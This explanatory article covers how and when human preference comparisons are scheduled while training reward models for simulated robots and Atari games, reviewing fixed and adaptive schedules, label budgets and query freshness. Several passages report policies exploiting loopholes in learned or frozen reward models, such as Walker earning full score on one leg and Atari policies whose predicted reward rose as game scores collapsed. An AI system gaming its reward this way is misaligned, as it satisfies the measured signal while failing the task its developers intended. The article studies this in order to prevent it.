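# Adaptive scheduling of human preference queries during reward model training

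## What is scheduled when a reward model learns from human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that learns to score behaviour from people's choices between pairs of examples. Developers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. A second network, the policy, chooses actions, and training adjusts it until its behaviour scores well. People's time is expensive and the policy keeps changing, so developers have to decide when to ask for comparisons, how many to request, and when to stop. Engineers usually make these decisions before training starts, which gives a fixed schedule. With an adaptive schedule, they depend on measurements made during training.

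Walker is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that must learn to walk. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a hand-written formula gives the policy a reward at every time step, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a Walker trained with the standard formula for this task earned the maximum score while using only one leg. When they replaced the formula with 200 human comparisons, Walker learned to use both legs.

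Each of those comparisons is a preference query. A person watches two segments, short clips of the robot's recent behaviour (50 time steps in PEBBLE, played as about a second of video), and says which is better. The reply is called a label. Most later work follows the set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which allowed four replies: left, right, tie, and "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. Its instructions for a similar Walker told contractors to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. At that rate, one person would need between 70 minutes and two hours to give 1,400 labels, the largest budget PEBBLE used for Walker.

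### From labels to rewards

The reward model, written $\hat r$, gives a number to every time step, based on the robot's state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. Summing over a segment gives that segment's total. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person will prefer segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0)}$$

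Only the gap between the totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which predicts who wins.

Training then adjusts the network to make the labels it has received as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labels so far:

$$L = -\left( y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] + y_0 \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

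Here $(y_1, y_0)$ is $(1,0)$ if the person preferred $\sigma^1$, $(0,1)$ if they preferred $\sigma^0$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose Walker takes a step in $\sigma^1$ and stands swaying in $\sigma^0$. The reward model assigns these segments average rewards of 0.24 and 0.22 per time step, which add up to 12 and 11 over 50 steps. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the step is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if the person prefers the step, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if they prefer the swaying.

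The size of the correction matters for scheduling. A label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite reply. That strength is 0.27 if the person picks the step and 0.73, almost three times as much, if they pick the swaying, which the model considered less likely. Once a reward model predicts nearly every reply correctly and with confidence, further labels of the same kind barely change it, and collecting them mostly wastes the person's time.

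### The training loop

PEBBLE's procedure is still a common default. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used its schedule for their Walker experiments in *Residual Reward Models*. For the first 10,000 time steps, the policy explores without human input, earning an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited (an estimate of state entropy, the spread of states visited). In the first feedback session, a person then answers a batch of queries about clips from the stored experience. The system fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.

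Next, PEBBLE replaces the old reward at every stored time step with the new model's score. This relabelling is necessary because its learning algorithm reuses old experience, which was scored by earlier versions of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need much more of it. After relabelling, the policy trains on the new rewards until the next session, when the cycle repeats.

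The exploration phase exists because random behaviour makes poor queries. An untrained Walker twitches and falls over. A person who sees two clips of it falling has little basis for choosing, and the reward model learns only about kinds of falling from their choice, since neither clip contains a stride. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that early queries can be odd, pairing a very bad clip with an irrelevant one. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot, exploration before the first session improved both learning speed and the final result.

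Waiting to collect labels also leaves the policy with no task to practise until the first ones arrive. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a quarter of their labels on robot tasks from a completely untrained policy (175 out of 700, in their main runs with people), because they considered a decent reward model important from the start. Cao and colleagues drop the exploration phase, starting from a rough reward written by a person or a language model and using labels to correct it. The right time to start collecting labels depends on what else is available to get the robot moving.

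### Four decisions about timing

The schedule determines when to begin asking, how often to ask, how many queries to ask each time, and when to stop. The last three are usually set by the session interval K, the number of queries per session N, and the label budget B. In PEBBLE's largest Walker runs, the first session came after 10,000 steps of exploration, K was 20,000 steps, N was 140, and B was 1,400.

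The label budget, the number of labels per session (N) and the number of steps between sessions (K) together determine when labeling stops. A budget of 1,400 at 140 per session covers ten sessions, so the labels run out after roughly 200,000 steps, and the policy then trains against a frozen reward model. Halving N with the same budget gives twenty sessions and extends labeling to about 400,000 steps. This link can confound experiments. On simulated robot-arm tasks, Cao and colleagues found that PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60% when they cut N from 50 to 5 or raised K from 5,000 steps to 20,000. But those changes also cut the total from 5,000 labels to 500 and 1,250 respectively, so the drop could come from worse timing or from fewer labels.

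Asking for comparisons more often isn't obviously better, even if the person is patient enough to answer, because each session changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives this as a reason to space sessions further apart as training goes on, so that the policy has more time to adapt to each new reward model and then produces more informative clips.

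All four decisions are separate from the choice of which pair to show. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, treats scheduling and pair selection as different design choices and varies each separately. Most research on efficient querying concerns pair selection. Christiano and colleagues, for example, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the 10% on which their reward models disagreed most. Such a ranking always produces a top 10%, even when no pair in the pool is worth asking about. Deciding when to ask or stop is harder because it requires judging whether the best available query is worth asking now.

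### Ensemble disagreement

Many proposed rules rely on ensemble disagreement, which is how much the predictions of several reward models differ, usually measured as the variance of the predicted probability across the models. The system trains these models (three, in PEBBLE) on the same labels but from different random starting weights. Their predictions should be similar where the labels determine the answer, but they vary where the labels leave it uncertain.

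Suppose three reward models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first of two Walker clips. The variance is about 0.11, and a label would show that at least one of the models is badly off. If all three instead give 0.5, the variance is zero because they agree that the clips are about equally good. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a measure based on the average alone could not tell them apart. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more labels can reduce from uncertainty that comes from randomness in people's answers and remains however many labels are collected. They therefore warn against selecting queries by the entropy of the predicted answer, which is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5. The difference may be smaller in practice than the theory suggests, since variance and entropy both beat random selection in B-Pref's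 tests on the four-legged robot.

Disagreement between networks is a rough indicator of error in the reward model. Three networks trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, so the variance can be low even when the reward model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues called their version "a crude approximation" and found that using it to choose pairs made results worse on some tasks.

### Simulated teachers

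Most of the evidence about schedules comes from experiments that used simulated teachers instead of people. A simulated teacher is a program that answers each query using the task's true reward function, which the learner never sees. Because it replies instantly, researchers can repeat a run ten times, and they can also use the true reward to score the finished policy exactly. The simplest simulated teacher, the Oracle, always prefers the segment with the higher total true reward.

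People are less reliable than that, so B-Pref adds errors to the Oracle one at a time:

| Teacher | How it departs from the Oracle |
|---|---|
| Stoc (noise) | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, using true totals |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Refuses a query when both segments are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | Discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |

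The noisy teacher errs mainly on close calls. It is wrong 27% of the time when two clips' totals differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a hard one. The short-sighted teacher gives about two thirds of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The thresholds for skipping and for ties rise with the policy's average return, so a teacher may judge a clip of a stumble early in training but refuse to judge it later.

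Wrong answers do far more damage than missing ones. In B-Pref, PEBBLE performed well when teachers skipped queries or declared ties, but often performed badly when teachers were noisy or made mistakes. Cao and colleagues tested another preference-based method on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. It succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of labels were reversed, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were reversed. Training on the true reward succeeded every time.

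These teachers are still in use, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five kinds of error at once to every query. However, they may not closely resemble people. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) points out that B-Pref's errors come neither from research on cognitive biases nor from human data. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared its authors' own labels with those of an Oracle-style teacher and found frequent disagreement on every task. In a maze, for instance, only the people considered which way the robot was heading. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only half the time, so it seems more likely that the labellers were judging by some other standard.

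Christiano and colleagues report more encouraging results on their robot tasks, where human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful, and were more useful on one task. However, each result with human labels came from a single run, and the labellers had explicit instructions on what to look for.

Two of the differences matter most for scheduling. The first is where people make mistakes. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue that people err more on some pairs than on others, for example when two clips look alike. They show that a leading method for filtering out bad labels can do worse on these patterned errors than on evenly spread ones. A rule that queries people when the reward model is uncertain may well send them the pairs they find hardest. Testing the rule with a teacher that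 errs evenly would not reveal this weakness.

A simulated teacher is also always available. Christiano and colleagues' contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates. The paper attributes the irregular progress of a one-legged hopping robot to one contractor's departure from the usual schedule. It also suggests that uneven labelling may have hurt the results on Atari games by concentrating the labels in narrow stretches of the game. A rule that picks the best time step for the next labelling session is of little use if no one is available to answer then.

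## How are fixed query schedules chosen, and how much do they matter?

A fixed schedule at least lets labelers know in advance when they will be needed, and it is easy to write down. The developer picks K, N and B, then decides whether labels should arrive at an even rate, mostly early or mostly late.

A uniform schedule, which PEBBLE uses, has the same number of queries in every session. A decaying schedule starts with many queries and has fewer as training goes on, and an increasing schedule does the reverse. One reason to collect labels early is that the policy trains on the reward model's scores from the start, and Christiano and colleagues worried that an untrained reward model could lead to the policy "irreversibly learning a bad policy". But clips of an untrained robot make poor queries, which is a reason to collect more labels later. A uniform schedule avoids this choice and has one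 less thing to set.

### The decay formula

Christiano and colleagues used a decaying schedule, which they called label annealing. After an opening batch from the untrained policy, they collected labels at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{c}{T + c}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far and $c$ is a constant: 2 million for the simulated robots and 5 million for Atari games. The rate starts at its maximum, falls to half when $T = c$, and falls to a quarter when $T = 3c$. They describe this as roughly halving the rate whenever the elapsed time doubles. That is nearly right late in training but overstates the early decline, since between $c$ and $2c$ the rate drops by only a third.

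Integrating the rate over time shows that the number of labels collected by time $T$ is proportional to $c \ln(1 + T/c)$. In a run ten times as long as $c$ (50 million frames, with the Atari constant), 29% of the labels arrive in the first tenth of the run, half in the first 23%, and 4% in the last tenth. The schedule collects labels faster early on but continues throughout the run, which matters because a reward model trained only on labels from the start did badly in the same paper's tests.

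On Atari, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 had therefore dropped out of the training set, including all 500 from the untrained policy. The early labels gave the policy a reasonable reward to optimize while it learned the basics, and after that the reward model could be trained without them.

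Lee and colleagues adapted the formula for B-Pref, where labels come in sessions instead of a steady trickle. They made the number of queries in a session proportional to

$$\frac{T}{t + T}$$

The letters swap roles here, so $t$ is the current time step and $T$ is a constant, defined as the length of an episode (one attempt at the task, after which the simulator resets).

That definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of their description. A Walker episode lasts 1,000 steps. With ten sessions 20,000 steps apart, starting after 10,000 steps of exploration, the formula would put 45% of the labels in the first session and less than 3% in the last. But Lee and colleagues report that the first session was twice as large under their decaying schedule as under a uniform one, which would be 20% of the labels. The formula gives 20% only if $T$ is around 60,000 steps, or sixty episodes. The reported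 doubling is probably closer to what they ran, so anyone repeating the experiment would be safer copying the schedule from the released B-Pref code than from the printed formula.

At least one open-source library for training reward models, imitation, uses a similar schedule by default. Its manual page, *Preference Comparisons*, gives default settings that collect 10% of the comparisons at the start and use a schedule named "hyperbolic". A hyperbola is the kind of curve that $c/(T + c)$ traces. The default isn't necessarily right for every task, though. The imitation tutorial on a pendulum task lists the query schedule among fourteen settings that its developers "approximately fine-tuned" for that one example.

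### How long labelling lasts

Under a uniform schedule, the link between B, N and K gives the length of the labelling period $D$, in training steps:

$$D = \frac{B}{N} \times K$$

The same formula works for a decaying or increasing schedule if $N$ is the average session size. These are some of the settings Lee and colleagues used for PEBBLE. Quadruped is a four-legged walking robot, and Meta-world is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

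| Task | B | N | K | Sessions | Labelling period (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 10 | about 200,000 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 10 | about 300,000 |
| Meta-world | 10,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 200 | about 1,000,000 |

For the two walking robots, they also listed budgets of 500 and 2,000 labels, with 50 and 200 queries per session. Because the number of queries per session (N) grows in proportion to the budget (B), the labelling period stays the same length, so any difference in the results comes from the number of labels.

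The Meta-world settings are practical only for a simulated teacher. At three to five seconds per query, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to answer 10,000 comparisons and would have to return 200 times.

Developers mostly choose fixed query schedules by trying several. Lee and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each task. On Meta-world, they chose the schedule for one of their baseline methods from four session intervals and five session sizes.

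### Does it matter when the labels come?

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE with uniform, decaying and increasing schedules, running each version ten times. Each schedule had the same total number of labels from the error-free Oracle teacher. The decaying schedule doubled the size of the first session, and the increasing schedule halved it. In most environments neither gave a big gain over the uniform schedule, and Lee and colleagues judged both to be less effective. They suggested that researchers try an adaptive schedule based on meta-gradients, a technique that adjusts a setting during training by estimating how a small change in it would affect the learner's results.

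This result has a limited scope. The three schedules differ fairly mildly, since on Walker with 1,000 labels they would begin with 200, 100 and 50 queries, and later sessions would bring each total to 1,000. The Oracle also answers queries about two falling robots, which a person might skip, and a decaying schedule would ask more of them. The uniform schedule may also have had an advantage if Lee and colleagues tuned PEBBLE's other settings while using it.

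They also changed the size of the sessions, not the time between them. A developer can make labels rarer by asking fewer queries per session or by holding sessions less often. Holding sessions less often gives the policy longer to adapt to each version of the reward, whereas the reward model still changes just as often if only the number of queries per session falls. An experiment that varies only session size therefore can't show whether the extra time to adapt helps.

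*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes R4, a method that varies the interval between feedback sessions. R4 learns from ratings, not comparisons. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as bad, neutral or good. The paper calls the schedule "dynamic", but it is set before training, so it is a fixed schedule. Each session collects 10 ratings (20 for a simulated humanoid). Sessions are frequent at first, partly to limit the influence of the reward model's random starting weights, and less frequent later.

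They then tested how much the schedule helped by removing it, removing R4's rule for sampling clips, and removing both, using simulated ratings on three tasks. On two of the tasks, R4 did about as well with both removed. Either feature alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave a small but consistent improvement. Asking early seems to help a little on these tasks, and choosing clips better can largely make up for not asking early.

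The learning method made a much bigger difference. With the same feedback budget on Walker, R4 finished with an average return of 737 and PEBBLE with 246. (The comparison counts one rating as equal to one preference label, but a preference label requires a person to watch two clips, so it doesn't favor R4 on viewing time.) If R4 loses so little without its schedule, the schedule probably explains only a small part of that lead.

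R4's developers also tried the early-heavy schedule on PEBBLE and the rival methods. Results stayed similar or got worse, so they kept those methods on uniform schedules in the main comparison. They found that rating-based reinforcement learning, one of the rivals, was sensitive to the schedule while R4 was robust, even though both methods learn from ratings. Using ratings rather than comparisons therefore can't explain the difference, and no single schedule shape is likely to be best for all methods.

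Eight people also rated clips for R4, but the clips came from a fixed set recorded beforehand, so the study could not test session timing.

### How many labels are enough?

Changing the label budget can have a large effect, though more labels don't always help. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, compared budgets of 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels on two Meta-world tasks, locking a door and opening a window. Their method picks pairs of clips in which the robot arm clearly moves, in a different direction in each, so that the clips are easy to tell apart. It also rewards the policy for visiting rarely reached places that resemble preferred clips.

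With 250 labels, the stronger version of SENIOR succeeded at the door task nearly every time. The other methods needed at least 1,000 labels to match it. SENIOR also kept improving as the number of labels grew, while some of the other methods did not always improve.

Ni and colleagues suggest that other ways of choosing pairs may introduce noisy labels, which then damage the reward model. This explanation is a little odd, because their teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which means none of its labels were wrong in the ordinary sense. Perhaps the problem is labels that are correct but have little to do with the task. If the arm barely moves in either clip, the teacher will still prefer the one with the slightly higher reward. The reward model then has to fit a distinction that is mostly unrelated to locking a door.

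There are also more mundane explanations. Each result is an average over five runs, so a single run that fails completely can lower the success rate by 20 percentage points. The labelling period may also have grown with the budget. In their standard settings for the door task, Ni and colleagues asked five queries every 5,000 steps. If they kept that schedule for every budget, 150 labels would last for 150,000 steps, while 1,000 labels would last for all one million steps of training, so the reward would keep changing until the end.

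A label budget that is ample for one task can be far too small for another. With 250 labels, PEBBLE succeeded 82% of the time on the door task but only 20% of the time on the window task. SENIOR's stronger version succeeded 98% and 90% of the time. The window task also used ten queries per session instead of five, so its labels ran out in half the time.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) halved the query budgets on three of six Meta-world tasks, from 200 to 100, from 500 to 250 and from 2,500 to 1,250, and got nearly the same final performance. They also halved the session size, which kept the labelling period the same. Their method already needs fewer labels because it first trains the reward model on simulated labels from ten other tasks and then adapts it to the new one.

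Another experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to learn to run at 1.5 metres per second. It compared three schedules, with 3, 5 or 10 queries every 5,000 steps and total budgets of 250, 500 and 1,000. Under all three, the method stopped improving after about 100 labels, which took about 167,000, 100,000 and 50,000 steps to collect. Progress therefore depended much more on the number of labels collected than on how long the policy had been training.

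The remaining 150, 400 or 900 labels added little, but the fixed schedules still required them. A developer could have saved most of the labeling effort by stopping at 100, but only by knowing that number in advance. The number would also be a poor guide to other methods, because Hejna and Sadigh had already trained their reward model on ten other running speeds. The new labels mainly had to identify the target speed. PEBBLE, which had no such pretraining, did not come close to the same performance even with 1,000 labels.

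### Longer gaps for real people

Hejna and Sadigh changed their schedule by hand when they replaced the simulated teacher with a person. They had been choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but many of those pairs looked identical to people. People often can't see the tiny differences in reward between two robot arm positions that a program can always detect. They also made mistakes, so their labels might contradict one another.

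They responded by letting people skip difficult queries, choosing more of the pairs at random, and training the policy for longer between sessions. They hoped the longer gaps would yield more data on the behaviour that the current policy had learned to favour as rewarding. The reasoning seems to be that a policy must train on a new reward model for some time before its behaviour reveals the model's errors. For example, if a mistaken label makes the robot push a window the wrong way, people can correct the error in a later session only once the clips show it.

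On the two Meta-world tasks that they tried with a person, the settings changed as follows:

| Task | Teacher | B | N | K | Sessions | Labelling period (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | Simulated | 200 | 8 | 5,000 | 25 | 125,000 |
| Window Close | Person | 64 | 8 | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 |
| Door Close | Simulated | 200 | 8 | 5,000 | 25 | 125,000 |
| Door Close | Person | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

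They doubled the interval but cut the number of sessions by more than half, so labelling finished earlier in training than it had with the simulated teacher. The reward model learned from fewer labels than the table suggests, because skipped queries counted towards the budget.

A longer interval makes the person answering queries wait longer. One experienced user trained four policies at once, two with each method, and took about 45 minutes to answer all the Window Close queries and about an hour for Door Close. Each Window Close policy had eight query sessions in those 45 minutes, or one roughly every six minutes. The wait depends on the speed of the computer as well as on K, so a schedule that is comfortable on one machine could be tedious on another.

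Under these settings, PEBBLE failed completely at Window Close and made some progress on Door Close. Both methods used the longer gaps, so these results can't show whether lengthening them helped. Hejna and Sadigh also made their changes together, ran each method only twice per task with human labels, and reported no comparison with the shorter interval. They chose 10,000 steps by judgement after seeing the labelling go wrong.

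## Should people judge behaviour once at the start or throughout training?

In Hejna and Sadigh's study, the user had to answer a new batch of queries roughly every six minutes. Answering them all in one sitting before training would be far more convenient, but the policy keeps changing during training, and its later behaviour may look nothing like the clips the user judged.

### How the policy outruns its labels

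Suppose Walker controls only how far it leans forward. Let $x$ be the lean in tens of degrees, and let the true reward for a clip be $2x - x^2$. The reward rises until the lean reaches 10 degrees and then falls, and beyond 20 degrees it is lower than for standing upright. The untrained policy leans between 0 and 5 degrees, so every clip the person compares comes from that range, and the clip with more lean is always the better of the two.

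A reward model that continues this trend in a straight line, $\hat r = 1.5x$, ranks every one of those pairs correctly. Its scores go wrong only at leans that nobody has judged:

| Lean | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10° | 1 | 1.5 |
| 20° | 0 | 3 |
| 30° | −3 | 4.5 |

Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so Walker leans further and further while its true reward collapses. A thousand more comparisons of clips between 0 and 5 degrees would not help, because they would all favour the greater lean. A single comparison of a 10-degree clip with a 20-degree clip would help a lot, because the reward model gives the 20-degree clip an 82% chance of winning, and the correction is large when the person picks the other one. But the 20-degree clip doesn't exist until the policy has started to lean that far.

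This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model makes predictions about data unlike the data it learned from. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call it the main reason a reward model with a low error on its data can still produce a bad policy. They also prove that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy even in the worst case. That guarantee can't apply to the Walker example, because the data include nothing beyond 5 degrees.

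### What happened when labelling stopped early

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. An error-free simulated teacher gave 700 labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game, compared with 5,500 in the normal Atari version, which collected labels throughout training. They did five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game. The early-only version performed poorly. They explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

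In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player loses almost every rally, so the early clips show plenty of lost points and very few won ones. The paper concludes that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

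That conclusion is a bit stronger than the experiment supports. The early labels were also about incompetent play, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking once from the effect of asking about clips of bad play. Asking once about a wide range of play might work much better.

A later experiment on nine Atari games comes closer to separating them. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained policies with 6,800 labels each, 500 at the start and the rest spread over the run. They then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The frozen model's labels covered good play as well as bad, and a finished reward model should make learning easier.

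Training new policies on a frozen reward model never made the results significantly better, and in three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) it made them much worse. The new policies found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores plummeted. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind when labelling continued during training, because clips of policies exploiting a loophole appeared in the queries and people's labels corrected the reward model.

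*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies the same problem, which it calls relearning failure, in continuous control tasks and small grid-like ones. A new policy may take a different route through the task from the one the labels covered.

These tests are harsher than the end of an ordinary PEBBLE run, when the label budget has run out but the policy continues from behaviour that people judged fairly recently. That policy can still drift away from the labelled behaviour, but it starts closer to it than a policy that begins again from random movements.

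### Asking about what the policy does now

Queries can be out of date even when the sessions are spread over a run. PEBBLE's queries, for example, can use old clips of behaviour that the policy no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why clever ways of choosing pairs often do little better than random choice. The chosen pairs may improve the reward model overall without improving it for the policy's current behaviour.

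They first showed this on a toy problem in which an agent crosses a flat square from one corner to the opposite one. The agent had eight labels in total, one per session, and each clip lasted five steps. Random selection and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Picking recent clips led to faster learning.

Their remedy is to draw queries only from the most recent episodes, usually the last ten, whereas their PEBBLE baseline drew from the last 100. Walker episodes last 1,000 steps and sessions were 20,000 steps apart, so the baseline's pool covered the last five intervals between sessions, while the smaller pool covered only the second half of the latest one.

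Hu and colleagues give an error bound to explain why this should work. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error per step on the behaviour that the policy currently produces. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and let $\alpha$ be the error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates future reward. Then

$$\text{average error in the policy's estimated value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

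With their setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated value. Errors on behaviour that the policy doesn't produce have no effect on the bound. The proof assumes that the mix of states stays the same from one step to the next, so the bound is better read as an intuition than as a precise limit. It also only concerns how accurately the system values what the policy already does, so it doesn't show that the system can recognise better behaviour that the policy hasn't tried.

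Their complete method, QPA, did better than PEBBLE and SURF on every robot task they tried. SURF is an extension of PEBBLE that also trains on the reward model's own confident predictions as if they were labels. These are the average final returns over five runs with a simulated teacher:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
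| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

On Walker, QPA with 60 labels beat PEBBLE with 150. On the humanoid, no method made much progress with 5,000 labels, so fresh queries couldn't make up for having too few labels.

Only part of QPA's improvement comes from fresher queries, because it also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs. But adding only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE still gave a clear improvement on three tasks, two with Walker and one with Cheetah. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of more than 130 points for all three methods on Walker with 100 labels.

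Hu and colleagues also tested how recent the clips should be. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole history. Using a very small pool of recent clips didn't always help either, perhaps because clips from only a few episodes are too similar to compare usefully. In a separate test on Cheetah with 100 labels from two people, QPA again learned more than PEBBLE.

Counting episodes is a crude way to measure freshness. A clip from yesterday's policy may still be typical of today's, and a recent clip may show a random stumble. A more direct measure is the clip's log-likelihood under the current policy $\pi$:

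$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Policy likelihood is high if the current policy would probably take the recorded actions in the same states. Hu and colleagues used it to check their diagnosis, and found that PEBBLE's chosen clips had low likelihoods. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, use it to choose the queries. Their method, PoLiCER, outperformed existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks.

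Heo and colleagues also warn that fresh queries alone can give guidance that is too local. The reward model can overfit to the early labels, which makes the system overestimate the reward its behaviour will earn. PoLiCER therefore sometimes resets the reward model and the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The critic's outputs determine when a reset happens, so this part of the method is already adaptive, although it controls relearning rather than the timing of queries.

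Another response is to broaden the queries a little. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu et al. make the policy explore poorly sampled behaviour close to its own, then mix typical and unusual clips in the queries. This improved on their baselines. The result seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that broader queries hurt, but the extra clips may differ in what they show. Exploration near the current policy can show what it might do next, whereas clips from the whole history mostly show what it did before.

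### The case for asking once

In the Walker example, asking once failed because the early clips covered only small leans. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm, REGIME, that explores widely before it asks for any labels. It assumes that $d$ known numbers, called features, describe each state and action, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights are unknown. REGIME then has four steps:

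1. Explore without any reward to learn how actions change the state. Use this knowledge to choose pairs of policies that differ in ways earlier pairs did not cover, and record a full attempt at the task by each policy.
2. Ask people to compare all the recorded pairs.
3. Find the feature weights that make their replies most probable.
4. Train a policy to maximise the resulting reward.

To choose the pairs, REGIME keeps a matrix $\Sigma$ that records which feature differences it has covered, starting from $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity matrix. If $v$ is the difference between two policies' average features, the algorithm picks the pair with the largest

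$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

and then adds $vv^\top$ to $\Sigma$, which lowers the score of similar pairs in later rounds. People's replies don't enter this calculation, so REGIME can choose every pair before anyone has answered a query.

Suppose Walker's features are $x$ and $x^2$, it can lean up to 30 degrees, and $\lambda$ is 1. REGIME first compares 0 with 30 degrees, for which $v = (3, 9)$. Repeating that pair would now score 0.99, while comparing 10 with 30 degrees scores 1.07, so REGIME picks the second pair next. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they will prefer 0 to 30 degrees about 95% of the time and 10 to 30 degrees about 98% of the time. Those percentages correspond to reward gaps of 3 and 4. The only weights that produce both gaps are 2 for $x$ and −1 for $x^2$, which give the true reward, $2x - x^2$, so the policy can learn to lean 10 degrees without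 more labels.

Estimating percentages takes many replies. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's total reward will be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible (among the policies considered) if the number of labels is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms and the other constants. (Here $\epsilon$ is a shortfall in total reward, not the error per step in Hu and colleagues' bound.) Halving the allowed shortfall requires four times as many labels. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. It does appear in the label requirement of an earlier algorithm that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison, because that algorithm asks for a label on every pair of recordings it collects. REGIME needs about as many recordings in total, but it uses most of them to learn how the environment works, which requires no human input.

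The factor $\kappa$ can be very large. When one recording is much better than the other, people nearly always give the same reply, so their replies reveal little about the size of the gap. The gaps aren't known in advance, so REGIME's theorem allows for the worst case. By the paper's definition, $\kappa$ is about 5 if the largest possible total reward is 1, and about 150 if it is 5. (The formula printed beside the definition doubles the exponents, which would make $\kappa$ larger still.) Since the theorem squares $\kappa$, a task with a maximum reward of 5 could need almost 900 times as many labels as one with a maximum of 1.

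This makes the theorem useful for understanding what drives the number of labels, but not for setting a budget. Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version in which people compare two actions in the same state, which usually gives a smaller factor. But people would have to judge how well each action would turn out if followed by the best possible policy, which a short clip doesn't show.

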